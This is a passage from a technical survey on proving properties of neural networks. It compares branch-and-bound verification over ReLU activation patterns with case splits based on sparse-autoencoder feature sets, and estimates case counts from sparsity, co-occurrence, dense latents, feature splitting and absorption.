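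If this bound proves the property, the program stops. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron and splits the region into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it is off. The neuron is linear in each part, and the new inequality may also narrow the ranges of other neurons. The program bounds each part and keeps splitting those it hasn't proved until it has proved everything, found a counterexample or run out of time. The finished tree of splits is a proof by cases in which each case fixes only some of the neurons. With $U$ undecided neurons, the proof can need up to $2^U$ cases, but it often needs far fewer because the loose bound can prove a part before every undecided neuron is fixed.

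*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such programs did under fixed time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and the other 1,182 with counterexamples. The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16.

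The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a theorem covers. The problems for VGG-16 start from changes to a single pixel, and most benchmarks concern a small neighbourhood of one input. One benchmark requires a guarantee over the whole bounded state space of a control system, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

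Even the best program, α,β-CROWN, can fail to solve problems on classifiers trained to be easy to certify. On six such networks, it left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the problems for one network. Another benchmark in the competition builds a second network from an existing one, so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons. The property is harder to prove for the second network, so the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons as well as on the function.

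These verifiers mostly cannot yet handle a full language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) adapted them to SAEs for models such as GPT-2, but had to treat each layer separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) while letting every number in the embedded input change slightly. One first-layer head provably kept its main target on 95% of 60 prompts for changes up to 0.001, but the certificate failed at 0.002. By the paper's calibration, changes of this size are 3–7% as large as the smallest change made by swapping one token for another, so the guarantee covers no text except the original. For deeper layers, the paper estimates an error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor, which is not a strict proof.

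### How many patterns there are

Since each of $N$ neurons is on or off, there are at most $2^N$ patterns. A single layer with $d$ inputs allows fewer when $N$ is larger than $d$. The boundary between on and off is then a flat hyperplane for each neuron, and $N$ hyperplanes cut $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N}{j}$$

regions. Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most $1+3+3=7$ regions, so one of the eight patterns of three neurons is always missing. The count reaches this maximum whenever the hyperplanes are in general position, as randomly chosen ones are.

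In deeper networks the boundaries bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier neurons, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks stay far below this maximum. Their theorem concerns a network with random weights and constants and at least as many neurons as inputs. For any sufficiently large cube of inputs $C$,

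$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of regions in } C]}{\mathrm{vol}(C)} \;\le\; \frac{(T N)^{d}}{d!},$$

where $N$ counts the neurons in all layers. The number $T$ depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change with the input and on how tightly the random constants cluster, and the theorem assumes limits on both. Depth does not appear in the formula.

Moving along a straight line through the input space shows why. A new region begins wherever a neuron's sum crosses its threshold. Crossing many times requires either very steep slopes or a finely tuned threshold, and random networks tend to have neither. Each neuron therefore adds only a few crossings per unit of length, so the number of regions along a line grows in proportion to $N$. In $d$ dimensions it grows like $N^d$.

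The theorem does not show whether training makes the slopes steeper, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training. They used small networks, such as one with three layers of 32 neurons, and counted only along lines and on two-dimensional planes. The formula $N^d/d!$ predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions for this network on a plane, and the count started near that value. It rose by no more than a small constant factor, even when the network had to memorise random labels, a task where more regions should help.

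A region could in principle have one face for every neuron, which would make its description long. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, built networks whose regions do have that many faces, but found that the regions of ordinary networks have few, both before and after training. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the number of input dimensions limits the average number of faces, however deep the network is.

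These results make activation regions look manageable only when $d$ is small, since $d$ is the exponent. Twelve layers of 3,072 neurons each, stacked as a plain ReLU network with 768 inputs, have $2^{36{,}864}$ conceivable patterns. The formula $N^d/d!$ reduces this to about $2^{5391}$, which is still too many to handle in practice. For a single layer there is no reduction, because random hyperplanes already produce the maximum number of regions.

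### One layer counted both ways

By the sum above, a layer with $d = 768$ inputs and $N = 3{,}072$ ReLU neurons has up to about $2^{2487}$ activation patterns. GPT-2 small has MLP layers of this size, although it uses a smooth function in place of the ReLU. The crosscoder discussed earlier, with 1,536 latents and 20 active at a time, has about $2^{150}$ possible active sets. By this count, using active sets instead of activation patterns reduces the number of cases by a factor of about $2^{2337}$.

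The comparison flatters the features in two ways. The activation regions fill the whole 768-dimensional space, whereas the active sets cover only the vectors that 20 latents can produce. More importantly, an active set doesn't make the layer linear. As the strengths of its 20 latents vary, the decoded activations move through a flat 20-dimensional slice of the space, and the neurons' hyperplanes cut that slice too. They can cut it into as many as

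$$\sum_{j=0}^{20}\binom{3072}{j} \approx 2^{170.5}$$

pieces. So a single active set can contain more activation patterns than there are active sets.

| What one counts | At most about |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns over all activation vectors | $2^{2487}$ |
| Sets of 20 active latents | $2^{150}$ |
| Activation patterns within one active set | $2^{170.5}$ |
| Active set and activation pattern together | $2^{321}$ |

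The last row is the fair comparison with the first, since the layer is exactly linear on every case in it. Sparsity still rules out nearly all the patterns, because most occur only far from any sum of 20 latents. But this holds only if the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. Any residual allowance $\varepsilon$ above zero thickens the slice into a 768-dimensional body, so the limit of $2^{170.5}$ no longer applies.

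### Finding the neurons a feature case settles

These limits assume that every neuron's hyperplane passes through the case, and with narrow intervals many may miss it. A proof can check each neuron in turn. Let neuron $n$ have weight vector $v_n$ and constant $b_n$, with the decoder's offset absorbed into $b_n$. Write $c_{ni} = \langle v_n, w_i\rangle$ for the effect of one unit of latent $i$ on the neuron's sum. For a case with active set $S$, intervals $[\ell_i, u_i]$ and residual limit $\varepsilon$, the smallest possible sum is

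$$z_n^{\min} = b_n + \sum_{i\in S}\min(\ell_i c_{ni},\, u_i c_{ni}) - \varepsilon\,\|v_n\|,$$

and replacing the minima by maxima and the minus sign by a plus gives the largest, $z_n^{\max}$. If $z_n^{\min}$ is positive, the neuron is on throughout the case. If $z_n^{\max}$ is negative, it is off throughout. Otherwise it is undecided.

Verifiers use the same test. Without the residual, a feature case is a *zonotope*, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments, one for each active latent. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes to propagate sets of inputs through ReLU networks. The two limits are exact for any single neuron, so a neuron that fails the test changes state somewhere in the case, or at least reaches its threshold.

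Suppose a neuron has the constant $-0.5$ and two active latents with effects $2$ and $-1$. If the first latent lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, the sum runs from $0.5$ to $3.5$, so the neuron is always on. If the residual can shift the sum by $0.6$, the lower limit falls to $-0.1$ and the neuron becomes undecided. The neuron is also undecided if the case allows the first latent to fall to 0, since the sum can then reach $-1.5$ even with no residual. A case that only lists which latents *may* be active therefore determines the state of fewer neurons than one that guarantees they are present.

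The test takes little computation. The checker computes the table of effects $c_{ni}$ once, which has 4.7 million entries for this layer and crosscoder. Computing both limits for all 3,072 neurons then takes about 123,000 multiplications per case, compared with 2.36 million for applying the layer's weights to a single activation vector. In a transformer, a normalisation step usually comes before these neurons, and the proof has to bound that step as well.

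Only the undecided neurons need further splitting, because each of the others outputs either its exact linear sum or zero throughout the case. With ten undecided neurons, the case contains at most 1,024 activation patterns, but with a hundred, even a case without residual can contain up to about $2^{69}$. As in branch and bound, the proof can first bound each undecided ReLU above and below by linear functions, then split only where the resulting bound is too loose.

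### Polytopes, directions and partial patterns

The choice between patterns and features is also a dispute about what a network's basic units are. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue for activation regions, which they call polytopes. Their main objection to treating directions as the units is that a direction should keep its meaning when scaled up or down, but in a nonlinear network it may not. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations on a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah. They proposed that polytope boundaries mark the range of strengths over which a direction keeps one meaning, since the network is linear within each polytope.

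Black and colleagues' experiments support part of this view. In an image classifier, the boundaries were slightly but significantly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and an untrained network showed no such difference. Grouping inputs only by the similarity of their activation patterns produced clusters with a recognisable common meaning, both in the classifier and in GPT-2 small. But when they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries, while the dense boundaries appeared when they scaled activations down towards zero. The number of boundaries between two activation vectors is therefore an unreliable guide to how differently the network treats them.

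Black and colleagues also found evidence that favours features over polytopes. Directions they extracted from GPT-2 small with a standard factorisation method mostly kept a single meaning across many polytopes. If that is common, treating each polytope separately repeats the same work an exponential number of times. They acknowledge that they gave up globally valid directions for locally valid ones and were not sure the exchange was worthwhile. They also had no way to break a polytope into parts that can be understood separately, whereas a list of features provides such parts.

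The objection about scaling is weaker against feature cases than against bare directions, because a feature case includes an interval for each latent's strength, which specifies the range over which its bound applies. The proof must justify that range by checking the neurons, and it can narrow the interval if too many neurons are undecided.

Two sentences that mean the same to a reader can fall into different feature cases. Ladner and Althoff replaced single words in sentences with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest SAE features before and after. At the worst layer of GPT-2, only 27% of the features on either list were on both. Even after retraining one of the SAEs to resist such changes, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that they would stay on the list under every substitution they allowed. The instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted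 next token for 21% of the single-word substitutions. It raises the number of cases and makes their labels harder to trust, though it doesn't make a bound invalid.

A third option, between the two, is to fix the states of a few chosen neurons and leave the others free. A specification can use such a *partial activation pattern*, for example by requiring a certain answer whenever five named neurons are on and ten others are off. A pattern that fixes $s$ of the $N$ neurons merges up to $2^{N-s}$ full patterns into one case. It needs no dictionary and has no residual, because it refers to the network's own neurons. But the network is no longer linear within the case, so the proof has to bound the free neurons, as it does with features. The case is also hard to name, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

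*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a kind of partial pattern, the *path*, as the basic unit. A path runs through one neuron in each hidden layer, and an input lies on the path if it turns on every one of those neurons. A network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons has $16^4 = 65{,}536$ paths but $2^{64}$ conceivable full patterns. However, as with single latents, an input usually lies on many paths at once, so the paths don't divide the inputs into separate cases. The inputs on one path may also be disconnected. In one of the paper's examples, they are the numbers from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, so a bound over the smallest interval that contains them all would also cover inputs that don't lie on the path.

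| Unit | What remains to bound | Number of cases | Human meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation pattern | Nothing, since the network is linear | Exponential in the input dimension | Little for a single region |
| Partial activation pattern | The free neurons | Depends on how many neurons it fixes | Only if the chosen neurons have one |
| Set of active features | The undecided neurons and the residual | Up to $\binom{m}{k}$ before splitting strengths | One label per latent, of uncertain stability |

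Full activation patterns work better when the region of inputs is small enough to leave few neurons undecided, or when the network has only a few input variables. They are exact in these cases, and branch-and-bound programs already handle the splitting. Partial patterns suit a property that depends on a few identifiable neurons, or a layer where the dictionary leaves too large a residual. Features make sense for theorems about many dissimilar inputs, such as texts, which would otherwise each need their own proof because no small neighbourhood contains more than one of them.

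One can also combine the two by using features as the outer cases and splitting on neurons inside the cases where the first bound is too loose. Gross told Filan that nonlinearities seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress, which suggests that much of the work would be in the inner splits. Whether this is practical depends on how many neurons a typical feature case leaves undecided. Splitting on about ten is trivial, but if there are hundreds and the first bound is too loose, a single case could take more computation than running the network on every text in the dataset.

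## Measuring sparsity and co-occurrence to estimate the number of cases

The binomial count is only an upper limit on the number of active sets. To find out how many occur in real text, one can run a network and its dictionary on a large sample and list the active sets that appear. The list is complete for a theorem about that sample alone, but a theorem that covers more text also requires an estimate of how much the list leaves out.

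### Counting the sets in a sample

To measure sparsity, we draw $N$ tokens from the kind of text the theorem covers and record which latents are above zero on each. These latents are the token's active set, and the size of that set is the token's L0. The mean L0 equals the sum of the latents' densities, since a latent that is active on 2% of tokens adds 0.02 to the mean.

Publications usually give only the mean number of active latents per token (the mean L0), but a proof needs the whole distribution. A token with $L$ active latents contains $L(L-1)/2$ pairs, so the tokens with the most active latents supply most of the pairs. If every token had 80 active latents, each would contain 3,160 pairs. If half the tokens had 20 and the other half 140, the mean L0 would still be 80, but the mean number of pairs would be 4,960. The upper end of the distribution matters even more for a theorem that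 caps the number of active latents. A mean of 80 guarantees only that at most a fifth of the tokens have 400 or more. With the full histogram, one can choose a cap and know what fraction of tokens it excludes. Shi and colleagues use $p$ for the probability that a feature is active and $k$ for the cap.

The next step is to count the distinct active sets in the first one million, two million and four million tokens, and so on, and to do the same for pairs and triples. If the count levels off, the list is nearly complete. If it doubles whenever the sample doubles, almost every token has its own set, and grouping tokens by active set barely reduces the number of cases.

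The sets that occur only once show how much is missing. If $F_1$ is the number of such sets, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that a new token has an unseen active set is $F_1/N$. To see why it works, write $P(A)$ for the probability of the active set $A$ and treat the tokens as independent draws. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{F_1}{N}\Big] \;=\; \sum_A P(A)\,\big(1-P(A)\big)^{N-1}.$$

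The right side is exactly the probability that a token has a set that none of $N-1$ other tokens has. The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen sets, not their number, so if that probability is 1%, there could be ten unseen sets or $2^{100}$.

Checking the finished list on fresh tokens gives the proof a high-probability bound to use in place of this estimate. If 2% of a million independent tokens fall outside the list, the true share is at most 2.3%, except with a probability below one in ten million. Neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent, so each token should come from a different text.

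When almost every set in the sample is new, it helps to look at the *entropy* of the active sets. In bits, this is

$$H \;=\; -\sum_A P(A)\log_2 P(A) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} h(p_i), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$. The two sides are equal only if the latents are independent. If all the active sets were equally likely, there would be $2^H$ of them. In general, fewer than $2^{H/\delta}$ sets are enough to cover all but a share $\delta$ of the tokens. This follows because $-\log_2 P(A)$ averages $H$, so it reaches $H/\delta$ on at most a share $\delta$ of the tokens. Every other set has a probability above $2^{-H/\delta}$, and there is room for fewer than $2^{H/\delta}$ of those.

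One can also calculate the entropy from the observed frequencies of whole sets, but the result cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For 4 billion tokens, this is about 32 bits. The sum over latents does not have this limit. It needs only the density of each latent, which a modest sample is enough to estimate for all but the rarest latents, but it ignores which latents occur together.

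### An example with five latents

Suppose that a dictionary has the latents $a$ to $e$, and that 1,000 tokens have these active sets:

| Active set | Tokens |
|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 400 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 200 |
| $\{a,d\}$ | 120 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 100 |
| $\{d\}$ | 80 |
| $\{a,e\}$ | 60 |
| $\{e\}$ | 30 |
| $\{a,b,c,d\}$ | 8 |
| $\{b,c,e\}$ | 1 |
| $\{a,b,c,e\}$ | 1 |

The mean L0 is 1.709 and the maximum is 4. The sample contains 10 of the 32 possible sets of features, and 9 of the 10 pairs and 7 of the 10 triples occur together on at least one token. Two sets occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next token has a new set is $2/1000$, or 0.2%. The seven most common sets cover 99% of the tokens, so ignoring the other three in a proof of accuracy would lower the accuracy it proves by at most one percentage point.

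Two patterns explain why so few sets occur. Latents $b$ and $c$ are always on together, so they act as one latent, which reduces the 32 possible sets to 16. Latents $d$ and $e$ are never on together, which removes another 4. Latent $a$ increases the number of sets. It is on for 79% of the tokens and combines with almost everything, and without it only 6 sets would be possible instead of 12.

The densities are 0.789, 0.310, 0.310, 0.208 and 0.092, and their separate entropies add up to 3.71 bits. Counting $b$ and $c$ as one latent lowers the sum to 2.82 bits. The entropy of the ten observed frequencies is 2.45 bits. The remaining gap comes from weaker dependence, mainly the tendency of $d$ and $e$ to appear without $b$ and $c$.

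### How large active sets are in public dictionaries

Researchers could run all of these counts on the newest public dictionaries. These include *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the layers of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 language models, including mixture-of-experts models. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues list SAEs with up to about a million latents and crosscoders that each span four layers. Google's download page for one of the models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, groups the L0 targets into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150). The exact value is in each SAE's configuration file.

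*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a mean L0 close to 100 for the standard SAEs in the first Gemma Scope. The paper also used transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same L0, transcoders harm the model's predictions more than SAEs on MLP outputs do, so an equal L0 does not mean an equally good fit.

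In their 2024 study of co-occurrence, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom report a mean L0 of 80.47 for one Gemma Scope SAE. The other SAEs of the same width at that layer have means from 22 to 445, so L0 depends heavily on the choice of dictionary. In the table, only the TopK SAEs from *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) have the same L0 on every token, as they were trained with 32 active latents.

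| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, SAEs | 16k to 1m | 10 to 150 | Training target |
| Gemma Scope 2, crosscoders | 64k to 1m | 50 or 150 | Training target |
| Jacobian SAEs, Pythia-410m | 65,536 | 32 | Fixed for every token |
| Gemma Scope, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 80.47 | Mean |
| Gemma Scope transcoders, layers 0–10 | 16k | 70 to 115 | Mean for each layer |
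| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | up to 49,152 | about 30 | Mean, ignoring values below 1.5 |

Clarke and colleagues used the cut-off in the last row to reduce noise, but a proof has to move the contribution of the dropped latents into the residual. Dropping ten latents with values of up to 1.5 can lengthen the residual by as much as 15. There is some reason to think that many weak latents are not real features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) decomposed synthetic activations with a known number of active features. Counting nonzero coefficients overestimated that number, but dividing the sum of the coefficients by the typical largest one came close to it for up to about 20 features. By a related measure, activations in four small BERT models were sparsest in the first and last layers, so the number of cases may also depend on which layer they come from.

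If the 16,384 latents in the Gemma 2 2B example were equally dense, a mean L0 of 80.47 would give each a density of 0.49%, and their entropies would sum to about 733 bits. Unequal densities lower this upper bound, and dependence between latents lowers the true entropy further. Nobody appears to have published a count of distinct active sets for any of these dictionaries, or a Good–Turing estimate. The true entropy could therefore be anywhere from a few dozen bits to several hundred.

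Indirect evidence suggests that the number of active sets is very large. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) took 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and adding up to five adjectives before it ("shovel", "yellow shovel" and so on). They inserted each phrase into the same short sentence and compared the active sets at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active for the noun alone, and longer phrases switched off more. They found similar trends for several types of SAE and for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

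In a synthetic test with sufficiently wide SAEs, the active set for two features together was close to the union of the sets for each feature alone. This doesn't hold for real text, where even a single adjective changes the active set considerably, so nearly every token in a varied sample may well have its own active set. If it did hold, one could assemble the list of cases from a much shorter list of single concepts.

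In a related experiment, finer units recurred less often. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) listed the parts of a network that mattered most for each of 1,000 examples of a task. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, those shared by at least half the examples made up 78% to 89% of a typical example's list. When the parts were single neurons, the shared ones made up about 4%. These lists contain important neurons rather than active latents, but a dictionary of thousands of latents also divides the network very finely.

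A proof can use larger sets as cases, with lower limits of zero so that their subsets need no separate cases. It then needs only enough large sets for each observed set to fit inside one of them. Measurements by Bolik and colleagues suggest that such merging would often be natural. Of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had an encoder value near zero at the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. The adjective had mostly removed the support for these latents without pushing against them. However, merging loosens the bound on interference.

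### Latents that are active on much of the text

Most latents are rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, they removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect signals already present in the network's activations.

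Sun and colleagues identified the role of many of these latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others make output tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely, and the latent for R is active on 16% of tokens. Some latents in the middle layers track the current topic, so the same latent may follow facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. Splitting the cases on one of these topic latents can double the number of cases without fixing any one property of the input.

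In the SAE at layer 25, 0.4% of the latents lie largely in a subspace that has little direct effect on the predicted token. Three quarters of these are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. If the dictionary has 16,384 latents, these percentages imply about 120 dense latents. They would be under 1% of the dictionary but account for at least 12 of the active latents on an average token. If 120 latents each had a density of 25% in the earlier example with a mean L0 of 80.47, the sum of the entropies would fall to 591 bits, and those latents would contribute 97 of them.

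A dense latent combines with almost every other latent, so its pairs are the ones a proof can least afford to drop. However, the geometry of dense latents offers a way to avoid splitting on them. They tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that two latents describe movement both ways along a single line. Most latents with a density above 30% have a partner for which the cosines of the encoder and decoder directions are both below $-0.9$. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two decoder directions, and let $f_1 \ge f_2$ be the strengths. Then

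$$f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 = (f_1-f_2)\,w_1 + f_2\,(w_1+w_2).$$

If the directions are exactly opposite, the last term is zero, and a single latent could produce anything that the two produce when both are on. For a cosine of $-0.9$, the last term has length at most $0.45 f_2$ and can go into the residual. The proof can then replace the pair with one coordinate that may be positive or negative.

More generally, a proof could treat the whole dense subspace as a set of coordinates with known ranges and use active sets only for the rest. The retraining experiment suggests that a dictionary for the rest would have few dense latents. The ranges would have to be wide enough for all the texts the proof covers, and the proof would have to include all of these coordinates. Even in the subspace with little direct effect on the predicted token, removing some latents changed the model's confidence in its prediction,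 mostly by changing the scale in a normalisation step.

Gemma Scope 2's training adds a penalty on latents that are active too often. If the dense signals do belong to the network, the information they carry must go into sparser latents or into the residual. A low count of dense latents therefore helps a proof only if the residual also stays small.

### Which latents occur together

Clarke and colleagues measured co-occurrence on 2.048 million tokens, using SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small and several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they compared the number of tokens on which both were active with $N p_i p_j$, the number expected if the latents were independent, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the latents' densities. Many pairs occurred together much less often than expected, and some occurred together more often. Larger SAEs had both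 a lower rate of co-occurrence and fewer pairs that occurred together more often than expected.

To find groups, they computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of latents, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then linked the latents with the highest similarities, raising the cut-off until no group had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up alone. One group in GPT-2 small has seven latents for the days of the week and an eighth, called the hub, which marks that the token has no space before it. Eight latents have 255 nonempty combinations, but only 14 remain if each token activates only the latent for its own day, with or without the hub.

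A group of latents in Gemma 2 2B distinguishes phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Its hub latent is on for every token in the group, so it adds no cases there. The other latents can be on together. For example, the "some of" and "all of" latents are both on for phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strength determines which meaning applies. A proof that needs to separate these meanings would have to split the case by strength, which may undo some of the reduction in cases from co-occurrence.

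*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in SAEs for embeddings of scientific papers. When the latents are sorted into families, the co-occurrence table contains blocks in which specific latents occur with a general parent latent but rarely with one another. If the children occur only with the parent and never with one another, a parent with ten children allows 12 active sets, compared with 2,048 for eleven unrestricted latents. But the counts for independent families multiply, so 100 such families would still allow $12^{100}$ sets, or about $2^{358}$. Independent latents are therefore the worst case for a list of active sets, although researchers like them because each one can be interpreted separately.

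The dictionary can also distort these patterns. In a synthetic test with known blocks of correlated features, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered the blocks better with an SAE designed for such structure than with a TopK SAE. A weak block pattern in an ordinary SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks block structure.

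Some papers summarize the co-occurrence table in one number. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the *effective rank*, which is higher when joint activity spreads over many patterns than when a few dominate. It is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it can't serve as a count of cases because it never exceeds the number of latents $m$, while $m$ independent latents can produce $2^m$ active sets.

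The largest published pair counts come from Farnik and colleagues, who trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and counted pairs made up of one latent from each. With 32 active latents on each side, every token has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs, so 10 million tokens have 10.24 billion, including repeats. These pairs matter for carrying a bound across the MLP, but they don't show which latents of a single dictionary occur together.

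Their statistics on the first 10,000 documents of a web corpus are still informative about rare combinations. For Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the pairs that occurred did so 63 times on average, but the median was only 2, because a few pairs are extremely common and most are rare. Each token supplies 1,024 pairs, so an average of 63 occurrences means about 16 distinct pairs per token of the sample. A median of 2 means that no more than about half of these pairs occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the next token will contain at most about eight pairs absent from the sample. The same calculation gives at most three for Pythia-70m and four for Pythia-410m. Even a list of pairs can therefore remain incomplete after a great deal of text.

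### Pairs that never occur in the sample

If two latents are independent and each is active on one token in 10,000, both will be active on about one token in 100 million. A sample the size of Clarke and colleagues' would almost certainly contain no such token. A zero in the co-occurrence table therefore does not indicate that two rare latents are mutually exclusive.

If the theorem covers a fixed dataset, the proof can drop every pair of features that never occurs in the dataset. If it covers a distribution of texts, the proof can put tokens with unlisted pairs in the leftover case and bound their share with fresh samples. This bound has to cover all the unlisted pairs together, because separate limits for each pair add up to a useless total. If a particular pair never occurs in 10 million independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below three in 10 million, but across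 134 million possible pairs, those limits add up to far more than 1.

A theorem about every possible input can't drop a pair because it is rare, since somebody could write a text that combines subjects the sample never combined. The proof needs a reason why the pair is impossible. For some opposite latents, the encoder's weights provide one. Let latent $i$ be active when $\langle e_i, x\rangle + b_i$ exceeds its threshold $\theta_i$. If latents 1 and 2 are both active, adding the two inequalities gives

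$$\langle e_1+e_2,\, x\rangle \;>\; \theta_1+\theta_2-b_1-b_2 .$$

For activations of length at most $R$, this is impossible whenever $\|e_1+e_2\|\,R$ is no larger than the right side. When $e_1$ and $e_2$ are nearly opposite, $\|e_1+e_2\|\,R$ is small, so the test may succeed without any data. Linear programming can extend the test to larger sets of features by checking whether any activation vector satisfies all their inequalities at once.

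This method will rule out few other pairs. If two latents have roughly perpendicular encoder directions, a vector that extends far enough along both directions will activate both latents, and the limit $R$ allows such a vector unless it is very tight. Excluding such a pair requires a theorem about which vectors the earlier layers can produce.

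## Choosing the dictionary size when features split and absorb one another

Researchers choose the number of latents before they train a dictionary, and the case counts so far have taken that number as given. But in a larger dictionary, some of a smaller one's latents split into finer ones, and others stop firing on inputs that fit their label. Both changes affect which tokens share a case.

### When one latent becomes several

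In *feature splitting*, a small dictionary may have one latent for fruit, while a larger one has separate latents for apples, pears and bananas. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a real example from a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents, where one latent fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lower-case l.

If a latent splits into $r$ latents and exactly one of them fires at a time, every case that contained the old latent becomes $r$ cases. If the new latents can fire together, each case can become up to $2^r-1$. When several of a token's active latents split, these factors multiply, just as they do when we halve the latents' intervals. The extra cases are worthwhile if the network treats the new latents differently, because each narrower case then gets a tighter bound. Otherwise, we check the same bound $r$ times.

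A split may reflect the training objective rather than anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data are two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a random dictionary with 1,000 latents gets a better training score on these data than the best dictionary with two latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The table lists four of them and adds the number of possible active sets, calculated from the mean number of active latents rounded to a whole number.

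| Latents | Mean active | Mean squared error | Possible active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | $2^{201}$ |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | $2^{316}$ |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | $2^{417}$ |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | $2^{549}$ |

From the first row to the last, the typical length of the residual falls by about 35%, since it is proportional to the square root of the error, and the number of possible sets grows by a factor of $2^{348}$.

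### When a general latent falls silent

Suppose a dictionary has a fruit latent and an apple latent. The natural description of an apple uses both, but training rewards sparsity, and the apple latent is enough on its own if its direction already includes the fruit direction. The fruit latent then fires on pears and bananas but not on apples. Chanin and colleagues named this *absorption*.

For example, suppose the fruit direction $w_1$ and the apple direction $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose also that 75% of tokens name no fruit, 20% name a fruit other than an apple, and 5% name an apple.

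| Token | Share | Activation | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fruit | 75% | $0$ | none | none |
| Other fruit | 20% | $w_1$ | fruit | fruit |
| Apple | 5% | $w_1+w_2$ | fruit, apple | apple |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly. The one with absorption uses 0.25 latents per token on average and the one without uses 0.30, so a sparsity penalty favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on synthetic data in which a general and a specific feature had these frequencies, and absorption appeared. When they made the features independent, the SAE recovered both correctly.

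Shi and colleagues describe the dictionaries between the two extremes with a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1. On an apple, the fruit latent has the value $1-\delta$, and the apple latent has the value 1 and the direction $w_2+\delta w_1$. Their contributions always add up to $w_1+w_2$, while the average total of the latent values falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ grows.

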